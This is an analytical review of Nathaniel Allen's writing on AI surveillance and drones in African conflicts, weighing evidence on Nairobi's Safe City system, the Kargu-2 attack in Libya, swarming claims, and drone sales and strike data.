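# Nathaniel Allen on artificial intelligence and drones in African conflicts

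## What did Allen and Okpali argue in 2022?

Nathaniel (Nate) Allen is an American political scientist who studies security in Africa and how digital technology affects it. He teaches at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US Defense Department institution, where he runs the academic programmes on cyber issues and peace operations. The Center lists his fields as cybersecurity, regional security and civil-military relations (the relations between armed forces and the governments they serve). Before he turned to AI, he had written for years about Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-eastern Nigeria, and about the ethnic make-up of African security forces. That background shows in his writing on technology, which often returns to the politics of the armies and governments that buy it.

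In February 2022 Allen and Marian "Ify" Okpali, a cyber policy researcher at the same centre, published *Artificial intelligence creeps on to the African battlefield* on Techstream, the technology blog of the Brookings Institution in Washington. It is a short commentary that draws on other people's research. Allen and Okpali were giving their own opinions, so it is not a guide to Pentagon policy. They argued that AI had begun to enter African conflicts through surveillance systems and drones, and that it would change those conflicts gradually.

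### What they mean by AI

Allen and Okpali use "AI" broadly to mean computing that simulates human behaviour requiring intelligence. They adopt the political scientist Michael Horowitz's idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a tank. An army buys cameras, aircraft or software that use AI for some of their functions, rather than AI as such.

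AI depends on what Allen and Okpali call a "technical triad" of data, algorithms and computing power, so its effects are hard to separate from those of digital technology in general. A face-recognition camera, for example, can't identify anyone without a database of faces. If a police force gets new cameras, radios and software in the same year and then makes more arrests, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to machine learning.

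A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, usually flown remotely by a person, and it doesn't have to use AI. Allen and Okpali conceded that most of the drones then in service had no publicly acknowledged AI-driven autonomy. As evidence of AI in weapons, they relied on a disputed attack by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 and a South African company's plans for a swarming drone, the N-RAVEN. Their evidence of AI in everyday use came from surveillance.

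### Fourteen countries

According to Allen and Okpali, fourteen African countries deployed AI-driven surveillance and "smart policing" platforms. These typically combine deep neural networks, which learn from examples how to sort images, with other models that search data for patterns and are meant to predict crime.

The number probably comes from an index that Steven Feldstein published in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a working paper of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In March 2021, Allen had credited Carnegie with a count of fifteen countries in another Brookings article, *The promises and perils of Africa's digital revolution*. He gave fifteen again, citing Feldstein by name, in *The Downsides of Digital Revolution*, a report he wrote with La Lime and Samme-Nlar at the end of 2022. Feldstein's appendix also lists fifteen African states. It is unclear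 why the February 2022 article gives one fewer.

How Feldstein built the index matters more than a difference of one country. With one full-time researcher and some volunteers, he combed news reports, company documents and other public material, most of it from 2017 to 2019, for 176 countries. He checked each country for documented presence of smart-city platforms, facial recognition or smart policing, so a single pilot project counts the same as a national network. He warned that firms such as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, may have reason to advertise their capabilities while governments hide theirs, and that he could not always establish "whether AI use is more speculative than real". In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, IPVM's reviewers found "significant fundamental errors" in the column that names the key companies in each country, and Feldstein revised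 parts of his work in response. The fourteen countries of 2022 are therefore best read as places where someone had reported such a system a few years earlier, and the count does not measure how much AI was in use there.

Feldstein's index also fits badly with the article's claim that AI in Africa was perhaps most widely used in areas with high levels of violence. The index lists Botswana, Mauritius and Namibia but not Somalia, South Sudan, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Feldstein attributed sub-Saharan Africa's low numbers mostly to technological underdevelopment, and he noted that Chinese soft loans had helped countries like Kenya and Uganda buy AI surveillance technology. This suggests that AI surveillance had spread to places with networks and credit, which often were not the places at war.

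Later counts use different criteria. Bulelani Jili, in the Africa Center's *Surveillance Technology in Africa* (2020), listed thirteen countries, including Malawi and Tanzania, which Feldstein had not listed. The list omits Kenya, although Jili describes Nairobi's cameras in the same article. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* put the number of African governments using Huawei's surveillance technology at sixteen. Feldstein's own update, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022), raised the world total from 75 countries to 97. Some of that rise may come from a wider definition, because the update also covers automated monitoring of social media, which the 2019 paper did not treat as a category.

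The most recent research is a 2026 study of eleven African countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. It found that their governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese smart-city surveillance, Inter Press Service reported in *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) puts Nigeria's share at more than $470 million. The study covered only a sample of countries, so it doesn't show how many on the continent have such systems. But two of the eleven, Mozambique and Senegal, were absent from Feldstein's 2019 list, so at least seventeen African countries now appear in one study or the other. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, was still repeating the older figure of "at least 14" after mid-2024, citing Allen and Okpali.

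### Plate readers and poachers

Allen and Okpali write that automated number-plate readers in Johannesburg had enabled the authorities to track violent, organised criminals with suspected ties to the Islamic State. Of the article's surveillance examples, this is the most closely connected to a jihadist network, but they give it only half a sentence and include no figures for arrests or convictions.

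Allen and Okpali give more detail on Liwonde National Park in Malawi, where rangers use a program called EarthRanger against poachers. According to ENACT (2023), a research project on organised crime in Africa, EarthRanger gathers past and live data on wildlife, ranger patrols, terrain and observed threats and displays them together. Allen and Okpali report that it detects patterns the rangers might miss, such as a rise in poaching around holidays and government paydays. They also describe a separate device, the "poacher cam", which switches on when something moves and uses an algorithm to tell humans from animals, and say it had contributed to at least one arrest. ENACT credits EarthRanger with helping to break up poaching rings in Grumeti, a game reserve in Tanzania, but the benefit it names in Liwonde is that villagers and protected animals live side by side more easily.

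Allen and Okpali then turned from Liwonde to war, writing that it was "not difficult to imagine" how a similar system might serve against insurgents. That would be a harder task. In a closed part of a game park at night, any human being is a suspect, so the camera mainly has to tell people from antelopes. In a village at war, almost everyone on camera is a civilian, and the camera would have to tell a farmer from a fighter dressed as one. The Liwonde case provides no evidence on whether it could. Allen and Okpali were also sober about the results against poaching. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the loss of tourists and the weak local economy drove poaching up, which outweighed whatever the technology had achieved.

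### Nairobi

Nairobi is the article's main test of whether such systems reduce violence, and more is known about it than about the other cases. In 2014 Huawei and the Kenyan operator Safaricom began to install a "Safe City" system in Nairobi and Mombasa. According to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, the project was to include a command centre with live video, high-speed internet for 195 police stations, a 4G police network with 80 base stations, 7,600 radio devices and links to 600 police vehicles. It was expected to cost about $170 million. About 1,800 cameras went up across downtown Nairobi. Most of this is communications equipment and AI is one part of the system, so Nairobi's results are evidence about the whole system rather than about AI alone.

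Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent from 2014 to 2015 in the areas the project covered, according to ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa*. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin checked this against police statistics in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They found a smaller fall in Nairobi, a slight rise in Mombasa, and by 2017 more reported crime in Nairobi than before the installation. The two sets of figures do not strictly contradict each other, because Huawei's covers only the streets with cameras and the police figures cover whole cities. But crime on those streets would also have fallen if thieves had moved a few streets away.

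Allen and Okpali wrote that crime incidents in Nairobi had "remained virtually unchanged since 2014", but the number of reported crimes fluctuated over that period. Francois (2020), in *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya*, quotes Kenya National Bureau of Statistics figures of 6,732 reported crimes in 2014 and 7,434 in 2017, a rise of about 10 per cent. Phionah Uhuru, in an essay for the Edgelands Institute, cites the bureau's figure of 6,686 for 2021, up 14.4 per cent on the year before. The 2021 total was almost the same as the 2014 total, but reported crime fell, rose and fell again in between. Allen had described the changes more precisely in his 2021 Brookings article, where he wrote that crime fell for a year and then "quickly crept back up to even higher levels".

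A flat line is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the system. Nairobi's 10 per cent would look like a success if reported crime in similar districts with no cameras had risen by 25 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but like a failure if it had fallen. The count also depends on how readily people report crimes and how well the police log them, so a system that puts 195 stations online could raise recorded crime while actual crime falls. A proper evaluation would compare districts with and without cameras, before and after the cameras arrived. Kenya's plan to extend the scheme to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret offered an obvious chance to do this.

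Nobody seems to have taken such chances. According to ADF Magazine, Tony Roberts, one of the researchers on the 2026 study of eleven countries, told the magazine *Jeune Afrique* that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness". In 2020, Jili had likewise found no robust evidence that surveillance technology reduced crime in Africa. The defensible conclusion is Allen and Okpali's more careful one, that there is "little hard evidence" linking smart cities with falls in violence, which leaves open whether the cameras do some good.

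The system's defenders say it helps responders act quickly. In January 2019, fighters from Al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, attacked an upscale hotel in Nairobi. Francois reports that the command centre used live tracking to find and send the nearest responders and retraced the route of the attackers' vehicle, and that the siege ended in less than a day. Allen accepted in his 2021 article that the technology had helped. That may well be true, but the people who vouch for it in Francois's account are a Huawei public affairs director and a police officer who was still at training college that day and watched the attack on television.

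The same Huawei director, Adam Lane, appears in the 2022 article as "David Lane". Allen and Okpali quote him as admitting that crime has causes, such as unemployment and inequality, which need very local remedies. They leave out what he adds in Francois's version, that the system "certainly helps with prevention and response to crime". This is a sales pitch, but the distinction is fair, because a tool can be useful against violence without addressing its causes.

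### Why evolution and not revolution

Allen and Okpali argued that AI was unlikely to transform the outbreak, duration or mitigation of armed conflict in Africa. They gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

Allen and Okpali begin with the causes of conflict, arguing that no algorithm can prevent poverty, political exclusion, land disputes or politicians who set one group against another. Nor can it cure the faults they see in many African militaries, which include corruption, human rights abuses, loyalty to particular leaders and a habit of seizing power. This is hard to dispute as an account of why wars break out, but it explains much less about how long they last or who wins. The AK-47 didn't resolve land disputes either, yet Allen and Okpali count it among the inventions that have shaped African wars as much as AI will.

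Allen and Okpali's next reason concerns insurgencies, in which armed groups outside a government's military make guerrilla attacks on the state, hide among the population and draw support from it. They argue that AI seemed most likely to improve remote intelligence-gathering and air power. These let an army hold its enemy at a distance and win pitched battles against troops and vehicles massed in the open, but insurgents mostly avoid gathering that way.

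Allen and Okpali therefore conclude that a state needs people on the ground. Beating an insurgency means governing contested territory and keeping order there for years, which people cannot do if technology "effectively removes them from the fight". This is probably the strongest part of their case, and it fits what Allen had long written about Boko Haram. However, the objection applies only to a government that uses machines in place of soldiers, not to one that uses them to help soldiers by watching the road ahead of a patrol or finding the men who ambushed it.

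The next difficulty is a lack of data. In 2022 fewer than one person in five used the internet in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan and much of the region around Lake Chad, and Allen and Okpali expected rates in many conflict-prone countries to stay low. People who are seldom online produce little data for an algorithm to analyse, especially where armed groups hold territory. This is a sound point about systems that rely on phone records, social media or city cameras, and Feldstein's list supports it. It applies less to drones, which collect their own data with onboard cameras. Internet use may also grow. Allen's 2021 article noted a projection that three-quarters of Africans would be online by 2030, though a continental average can hide much lower rates in countries such as South Sudan.

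Finally, Allen and Okpali predicted that armed groups would adopt the new tools themselves and find ways to exploit or negate those of the state. They acknowledged that the evidence so far documented what governments were doing, not how their opponents responded. Allen and colleagues gave an example of such a response at the end of the year. American drone strikes killed many of Al-Shabaab's leaders in 2013 and 2014, probably after the Americans had monitored their mobile devices, and the group responded by briefly banning internet use in the territory it held. The case involved no documented use of AI, but it shows how simple a countermeasure can be.

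Allen and Okpali concluded that AI would "extend the eyes and lengthen the fists of state armies" without changing who does the fighting. They expected it to be used alongside older weapons such as pickup trucks with mounted guns and homemade bombs. In the same closing passage, they also wrote that AI was "transforming the tools and tactics of warfare". They seem to have meant that tactics could change a lot while the outbreak and outcome of wars changed little, which would make the two statements compatible. But they didn't say how much change would count as revolution rather than evolution, so their forecast of steady change is hard to disprove.

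Allen and Okpali discuss risk in less depth. They warn that African states may overinvest in AI and neglect its side effects, and that armed groups may one day attack people with swarms of cheap drones. They say little about how governments use surveillance against their own citizens, although a month earlier Allen and Catherine Lena Kelly had argued in an article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies that digital repression was damaging African security. Uganda, for example, reportedly used its camera network to identify and arrest more than 800 activists during protests in 2020, according to Allen and colleagues. Francois cites a newspaper report that a traffic officer in Nairobi's police command centre had helped a private auctioneer find people who were behind on their loans. In their February 2022 article, Allen and Okpali mention global calls for a ban on autonomous weapons but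 propose no detailed rules of their own for weapons or cameras. They hardly address civilian casualties or who would be legally responsible if an algorithm got a strike wrong.

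## How autonomous are the weapons used in African wars?

In their Brookings article, Allen and Okpali describe lethal autonomous weapons as systems that combine live sensor data with AI to "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Under this definition, a person may still launch the weapon and decide where it will search, but software must then pick the target and start the attack. A drone that flies itself to a battlefield but waits for its pilot to fire isn't an autonomous weapon.

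Other sources define autonomous weapons differently. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students, reprints a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors match something nearby to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, and the weapon doesn't have to use AI. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, define the term more narrowly. They call a weapon that repeats pre-programmed actions "automated" and keep "autonomous" for one that uses AI to change its course of action, though they admit that the distinction is blurred.

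Allen and Okpali wrote that the first use of an autonomous weapon in combat may have taken place in Libya in March 2020, depending on how one interprets the definition. That also depends on whether a weapon counts as autonomous because it can choose its own targets or only when it does so.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In April 2019, forces led by the warlord Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey sent the government frigates, air defences, artillery, jamming equipment and drones. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister announced a counter-offensive, and Haftar's troops eventually fell back.

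The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys and attacked them from a distance. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, weighs about 7 kilograms, carries a warhead of roughly 1 kilogram and destroys itself by diving on its target.

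These sentences are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The "or" makes it unclear which weapons hit which convoys. A drone that doesn't require a link to its operator may still have had one, so the Panel's description of the programming doesn't show that any Kargu-2 chose a target by itself. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reprints, that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn read the report as heavily implying that it was.

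The UN Panel of Experts on Libya also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and KPBS (2021), a Californian broadcaster, pointed this out. The Verge reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks. But in the Panel's text those words follow a sentence about Pantsir S-1 systems, the air-defence missiles that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar, and the casualties were missile launchers. Howitzers and rocket artillery were also firing during the offensive, which would make it hard to attribute any particular death to a small drone.

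Even the date is uncertain. The prime minister announced the offensive in March 2020, and the Panel wrote that the attacks came "subsequently". It identified the delivery of the Kargu-2 on 27 May. The government side retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June, so the drones may well have struck in April, May or June. Allen and Okpali, like many others, date the attack to March.

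It is also unclear how the Panel could have known what mode the drones were in. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis, notes that the investigators worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and relied largely on testimony and social media. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, they could hardly have established that nobody was controlling them. Kallenborn thinks autonomy is hard to verify in general, because a Kargu-2 that picks its own target looks the same as one with a pilot.

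The manufacturer, STM, advertised the Kargu-2 as using onboard machine learning against vehicles and people. After the UN report became news, the company denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator presses a button and can call off the attack at any time before the strike, EurAsian Times reported, citing Nikkei Asia. STM had an interest in both accounts, since impressive advertising helps sell the drone and a denial helps the company avoid blame for the first killing by a robot. A post on the ICRC's blog (2023) cites the Kargu-2 as an example of the problem that much of what outsiders know about such weapons comes from sources close to their sellers.

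Later writers have often dropped the doubts. Oyewole and colleagues call Libya the first well-known case of a lethal autonomous weapon in African combat, but they rely on the UN report as evidence that it happened. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, is more careful and writes in *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?* that the case "allegedly" took place. The government's forces had a weapon that its maker advertised as able to find and attack targets, and the Panel believed they had used it. Nobody has shown publicly that it attacked without an operator's approval, or that it killed anyone.

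### The Harpy and the case for continuity

Allen and Okpali note that other experts classify the Kargu-2 as a loitering munition rather than an autonomous weapon. A weapon can be both, because "loitering" describes how it flies and "autonomous" describes who or what selects the target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon in its account of the fighting and a loitering munition in its list of illegal arms transfers.

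Allen and Okpali rely on the military technology journalist Kelsey Atherton for their comparison with older weapons. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, Atherton traces loitering munitions to the problem of radar-guided anti-aircraft missiles, which brought down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, was one answer. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it circles there and dives on any radar whose signal it detects. Waiting is useful because enemy crews often switch their radars off to hide them. Atherton says the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, compared with about four and a half minutes for the HARM, an American anti-radar missile.

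Weapons that pick out their own targets after launch have existed for decades, which supports Allen and Okpali's view that AI continues an older trend towards automation. They write that the Kargu-2 and the Harpy differ mainly in how they detect a target: the Kargu-2 uses AI to recognise images, while the Harpy picks up radar emissions. (They call the Harpy's sensors "electro-optical", which normally means cameras, but radar emissions are radio waves.) If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, the Kargu-2 can't have been the first. It may not even have been the first in that war, because the UN Panel's list also includes a Harpy, delivered to the same side, which the Panel identified seven weeks before the Kargu-2.

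Automated weapons had also killed people in Africa before 2020, though by accident. Oyewole and colleagues describe how a computerised anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a training exercise in South Africa in October 2007 and fired out of control, killing nine soldiers and injuring fourteen. Investigators suspected a software error, but a mechanical fault was also possible.

Drones that identify targets by camera resemble the Harpy more in how they work than in the danger they pose. A radar transmitter strong enough to attract a Harpy almost certainly belongs to an armed force, while a human shape on a camera may belong to anyone. As Kallenborn told The Verge, a child in the street won't be carrying a powerful radar in a backpack, but an image-recognition system might mistake the child for a soldier. Atherton's Brookings piece adds that bad weather can defeat the camera, the software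 can label a tree as a person, and the drone can misjudge its distance. Replacing a radio receiver with a camera and a classifier is a modest engineering change, but the weapon must then identify targets that soldiers themselves often get wrong.

### What most African armies fly

The Kargu-2 is unusual. Most of the larger drones in African service are flown remotely, and only parts of the flying are automated. Oyewole and colleagues searched an international database of arms transfers from 2000 to 2024 and found that nineteen African countries and the African Union had bought 167 drones with some autonomous feature. The Turkish TB2 can taxi, take off, cruise and land autonomously. They describe the Chinese CH-4 and Wing Loong-1 as primarily remotely piloted but able to follow a planned route. A person still watches the video from these aircraft and decides whether to fire.

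Only a few entries suggest greater autonomy. Chad's single Aksungur, a Turkish armed drone, has an automatic target recognition system, and the maker of Algeria's four Chinese WJ-700s designed them for autonomous missions that include strikes. These descriptions come from manufacturers and the defence press, so they don't show how either air force uses the aircraft. Target recognition also doesn't make a weapon autonomous, since software that draws a box around a truck leaves the operator to decide whether to strike. However, the Institute for Security Studies points out that people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion.

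It is harder to say how far weapons like the Kargu-2 have spread. ADF Magazine reported that militaries across Africa had bought or ordered it. Oyewole and colleagues don't list it for any country, but they also leave out the Kargu-2s that the UN Panel found in Libya, so the omission is weak evidence that African militaries don't have it.

Some uses of AI in drones don't involve choosing targets. Morocco, for example, uses it to predict when its drones need maintenance, ADF reported in 2026. In 2024, off the coast of Gabon, the US Navy demonstrated the Triton, an autonomous vessel that can travel on or below the surface. Oyewole and colleagues count the Triton and the Kargu-2 as two prominent cases of autonomous systems in Africa, but the Triton was there to gather information and carried out no attack.

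However, targeting software is reaching the kind of aircraft that African armies already own. In 2025 Baykar, which makes the TB2, tested a version called the TB2T-AI, whose onboard AI identifies and tracks targets, according to ADF's *Analysts Weigh Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Purposes* (2025). If African buyers of the TB2 move to the new model, they will acquire more automated targeting without having set out to buy an autonomous weapon. That would fit Allen and Okpali's view that AI arrives inside other equipment.

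### Swarms

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, for instance by dividing up targets or closing a gap when one is shot down. Allen and Okpali expected the next generation of drones to use swarm technology, citing the N-RAVEN, made by the South African company Paramount. They wrote that it would be able to fly in groups of up to twenty and that foreign buyers could manufacture it in their own countries.

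Allen and Okpali's article appeared in February 2022 and dates the N-RAVEN's launch to "February", which reads as though it had just happened. Paramount Group (2021) had announced the weapon a year earlier, on 22 February 2021, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Aviation Week's *Paramount Group Launches N-Raven UAS Development* (2021) described the event as the start of development for a 41-kilogram munition with a range of up to 250 kilometres. The chief executive of Paramount's aerospace company later told Parakala (2023), a reporter for the defence publisher Janes, that development had begun in August 2022. On that account, the weapon Allen and Okpali offered as evidence of the next generation was still a concept when they wrote.

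By February 2023 the company had a more definite plan, to start production in April and make its first deliveries in October. It said, without naming a buyer, that this would meet urgent requirements of armed forces around the world. According to Defence Redefined's *IDEX 2023* (2023), there were three versions. One flew to a location by GPS, and the other two used cameras to detect, recognise and track a target. The swarming model was not among them. Shephard Media's *IDEX 2023* (2023) reported that it was still in development for 2024. Two years after the launch, the company was preparing to sell a fairly conventional loitering munition, without the swarming feature that was the reason for the N-RAVEN's inclusion in the article.

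Reports of "swarm" attacks in Sudan's civil war call for similar caution. An army or militia can launch a dozen drones within a few minutes, each following its own route to its own coordinates, and they will arrive together without exchanging any information. To people on the ground, drones that were coordinating with each other would look much the same. To tell the difference, investigators would need to recover the software or radios that connected the drones, or observe the group reassigning targets after losing some of its members. Without such evidence, "many drones at once" is the safer description. Defenders may run out of ammunition in either case.

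### Allen's later statements

In 2022 Allen and Okpali hedged their claim about Libya and concluded that humans would "remain the main actors" in armed conflict. Allen sounded more certain at an Africa Center webinar on 14 March 2025. He said it was clear, five years after the attack in Libya, that "this was not the last attack of this kind". He also said that warfare was "becoming increasingly autonomous" and that AI was one of the main causes.

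He was plainly right if "this kind" meant attacks by small exploding drones. But if he meant attacks by weapons that select their own targets, even the Libyan case is unproven, and ADF's account of the webinar contains no other African case. The African examples from another speaker, Sam Segun, were of AI used for detection. Seventeen countries use a program called Skylight to spot illegal fishing from satellite and maritime data, and cameras in a Tanzanian reserve have helped to arrest 30 poachers since 2018.

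There is still a good military reason to expect Allen to be right that weapons will become more autonomous. In Libya, Turkish jamming neutralised Haftar's armed drones and small surveillance drones. An army that has lost drones this way will want ones that can keep operating without a link to their operator, but without that link the operator can't approve or stop an attack. Atherton similarly argues that requiring direct human control would weaken these weapons on the battlefields where they are most useful. The Institute for Security Studies says many of Africa's arms suppliers, including China, Russia and Turkey, are committed to developing autonomous weapons, and it expects such weapons to reach the continent "sooner or later".

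Allen told ADF that he "wouldn't rule out" insurgents acquiring drones that guide themselves to a target, and that he was worried by how quickly the technology was spreading. He considered AI-generated disinformation the more immediate risk. He was discussing *Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Defense Forces*, a guide for military planners produced under his leadership and published by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies in February 2026. ADF also cited a count of at least 69 insurgent drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023, but it did not report that any of those drones had chosen its own target.

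## Who supplies the drones, and have they decided wars?

Three years after the Brookings article, Allen (2025), in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*, gave figures on who sells drones to African buyers and how often drones strike. He wrote that "a new age of autonomous warfare has begun", but his figures cover drones in general, without separating those that use AI from those that don't.

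Allen tracked drone sales by combining his own research with records from the magazine Military Africa and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He took data on strikes from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which compiles reports of political violence. He found that at least 31 African countries had acquired drones over two decades, with at least 15 deals every year since 2020.

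### Suppliers, buyers and producers

Allen counts acquisition agreements, each a deal between one supplier and one buyer for anything from several drones to more than a dozen. Turkey has the most with 32 agreements, including 28 since 2021. China has 27, Israel 18 and the United States 15. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* gives the same four totals. The order of Allen's chart suggests nine for Iran and seven for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but those two figures are less certain.

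This method gives small and large orders equal weight. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises Military Africa's data on the number of aircraft instead, and Turkey drops to third by that measure.

| Supplier | Agreements (Allen) | Aircraft (Small Wars Journal) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 32 | 291 |
| China | 27 | 587 |
| Israel | 18 | 325 |
| United States | 15 | 247 |

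The columns cover different years because Military Africa's records go back to 1980, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the average deal size. More than half of the Israeli aircraft went to Morocco, and African states bought only 29 of the American ones after 2020. Turkey's lead is therefore in recent deals. Neither column measures military power, because a surveillance drone that weighs less than a pound and an aircraft that drops 2,000-pound bombs each count as one.

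Even the aircraft counts are rough. The Bayraktar TB2 is Turkey's best-known MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone, and it can watch and strike over long distances. Military Africa records 143 TB2s in eleven African countries. In allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*, Brendon Cannon of Khalifa University cites estimates of about 40 in more than ten countries, and notes that the real sales figures are not public.

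Nigeria made the most agreements (18), followed by Algeria (15), Ethiopia (12) and Morocco (11). Of those four, only Ethiopia is among the six countries where ACLED recorded 93 per cent of drone strikes; the others are Sudan, Burkina Faso, Mali, Libya and Somalia. Many African drones are probably used to watch borders or deter a neighbour. Some buyers in Allen's chart aren't recognised governments, including Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitaries fighting Sudan's army.

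Companies in nine African countries make military drones: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa, Sudan and Tunisia. Allen puts their share of the African market at about 12 per cent. South Africa has built drones since the 1970s and leads Military Africa's list with 94 aircraft, ahead of Nigeria (36), Algeria (29) and Ethiopia (21). These four countries account for about 9 per cent of the aircraft recorded, so Allen's figure for all nine is plausible.

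### Why governments buy Turkish

A TB2 costs roughly $5 million, according to Cannon. Allen says a typical package has six aircraft, plus ground control stations and other equipment that crews train for months to use. The aircraft alone would cost about $30 million, which is still cheap compared with an air force of jets and attack helicopters. But the Modern War Institute's analysts point out that the price excludes munitions, spare parts and trained crews, and that a government that hires contractors to fly its drones depends on a foreign firm.

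Turkey also attaches no human rights conditions to its sales, as the researcher Djenabou Cisse notes in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's drone industry fuels African conflicts*. This may explain why a government would choose Turkey over the United States. China sells without such conditions too, so the TB2's combat record in Syria, Libya and the Caucasus probably matters more to governments that choose Turkey over China. Allen also thinks buyers want modern weapons from outside the supply chains of the major technological powers.

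Turkey has also used African interest in its weapons to gain political influence, Federico Donelli wrote in a 2022 brief for SWP, a German research institute. African leaders have political motives for buying drones too. Djibouti showed off its TB2 in an independence day parade in 2022, although it faces little threat from insurgents. Some rulers may hope that new equipment will keep their officers loyal, but the Modern War Institute's analysts doubt that this works. Burkina Faso's junta bought five TB2s and two of the larger Akincis, and still faced an alleged coup attempt in April 2025 by members of the president's own guard.

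### Strikes since 2011

The United States carried out the first confirmed drone strike in Africa on 23 June 2011, hitting a convoy carrying two leaders of Al-Shabaab near the Somali port of Kismayo. Allen counts at least 900 strikes in 15 countries since then, with more than 3,000 deaths. In 2024 alone there were 484 strikes and 1,176 deaths, over half of all the strikes and more than a third of the deaths. In 2020 there were 31 strikes and 69 deaths. Of the 2024 strikes, 264 were in Sudan and 145 were in the countries of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

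Allen warns that these figures probably underestimate drone use. ACLED can only count what people report, and the Ethiopian government cut off communications across the northern region of Tigray during the war there. If reporting has improved since then, that explains part of the increase, but a fifteenfold rise in four years is too large to be explained by better reporting alone.

The number of strikes is a poor measure of their effect. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025), in *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, cite ACLED's finding that only 12 of the RSF's 56 drone missions in the first eleven months of 2024 hit their target. ACLED's totals also don't separate MALE drones from small ones.

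### Four wars

Allen argues that MALE drones caused decisive shifts in territory in Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan. They were devastating against forces in the open that had long supply lines and poor air defences. But he says drones don't necessarily decide how a war ends.

In Libya, the TB2 helped the Tripoli government defeat Haftar's offensive in 2020, and Allen calls its role decisive. Turkey's air defences and jammers helped too, so it is hard to say how much the drones achieved by themselves. Drones then helped to keep Libya divided. The government lacked the strength to retake the east from Haftar, who had his own drones and the support of Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Kurtz and colleagues describe how Emirati drones, and later Russian warplanes, protected his desert base at al-Jufra. Attackers would have had to cross hundreds of kilometres of open ground, far from the Turkish air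 defences.

In 2021 Tigrayan rebels advanced to within 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital. The government bought more drones from Turkey, China, Iran and the UAE, and by December it had driven the rebels back to Tigray. In *Deadly Skies*, Zelalem (2025) judges that the capital would almost certainly have fallen without the drones.

Allen and Zelalem disagree about why the war ended. Allen writes that the army had surrounded Tigray's capital by 2022, which led to a ceasefire and the rebels' disarmament. Zelalem emphasises the army's heavy losses on the offensive and the ruined economy, and thinks the government made peace because victory would be neither quick nor easy. He also suspects that drones prolonged the war, since the success of 2021 probably convinced officials that they could win without negotiating. More than 100,000 people died in combat across Ethiopia in 2022.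 No one can know whether the government would have negotiated sooner without drones, but his argument is serious, because drones could have both saved the government and prolonged the war. In the regions of Oromia and Amhara, where rebels retreat to the countryside, years of drone strikes have not dislodged them.

In Sudan, the army made over 90 per cent of the recorded drone strikes up to early 2025. Allen considers its Turkish and Iranian drones crucial to the offensives that pushed the RSF out of populated areas in and around Khartoum. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, blamed Iranian drones for his loss of Wad Madani in January 2025. He had reason to blame foreign technology for his defeat, but Kurtz and colleagues also regard the drones as a critical factor. But they note that the army carried out more than three times as many strikes with crewed aircraft as with drones, and that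 most of its drone strikes were fairly close to Khartoum. MALE drones typically reach about 200 kilometres, while El Fasher, a besieged city in Darfur, is about 800 kilometres from the capital.

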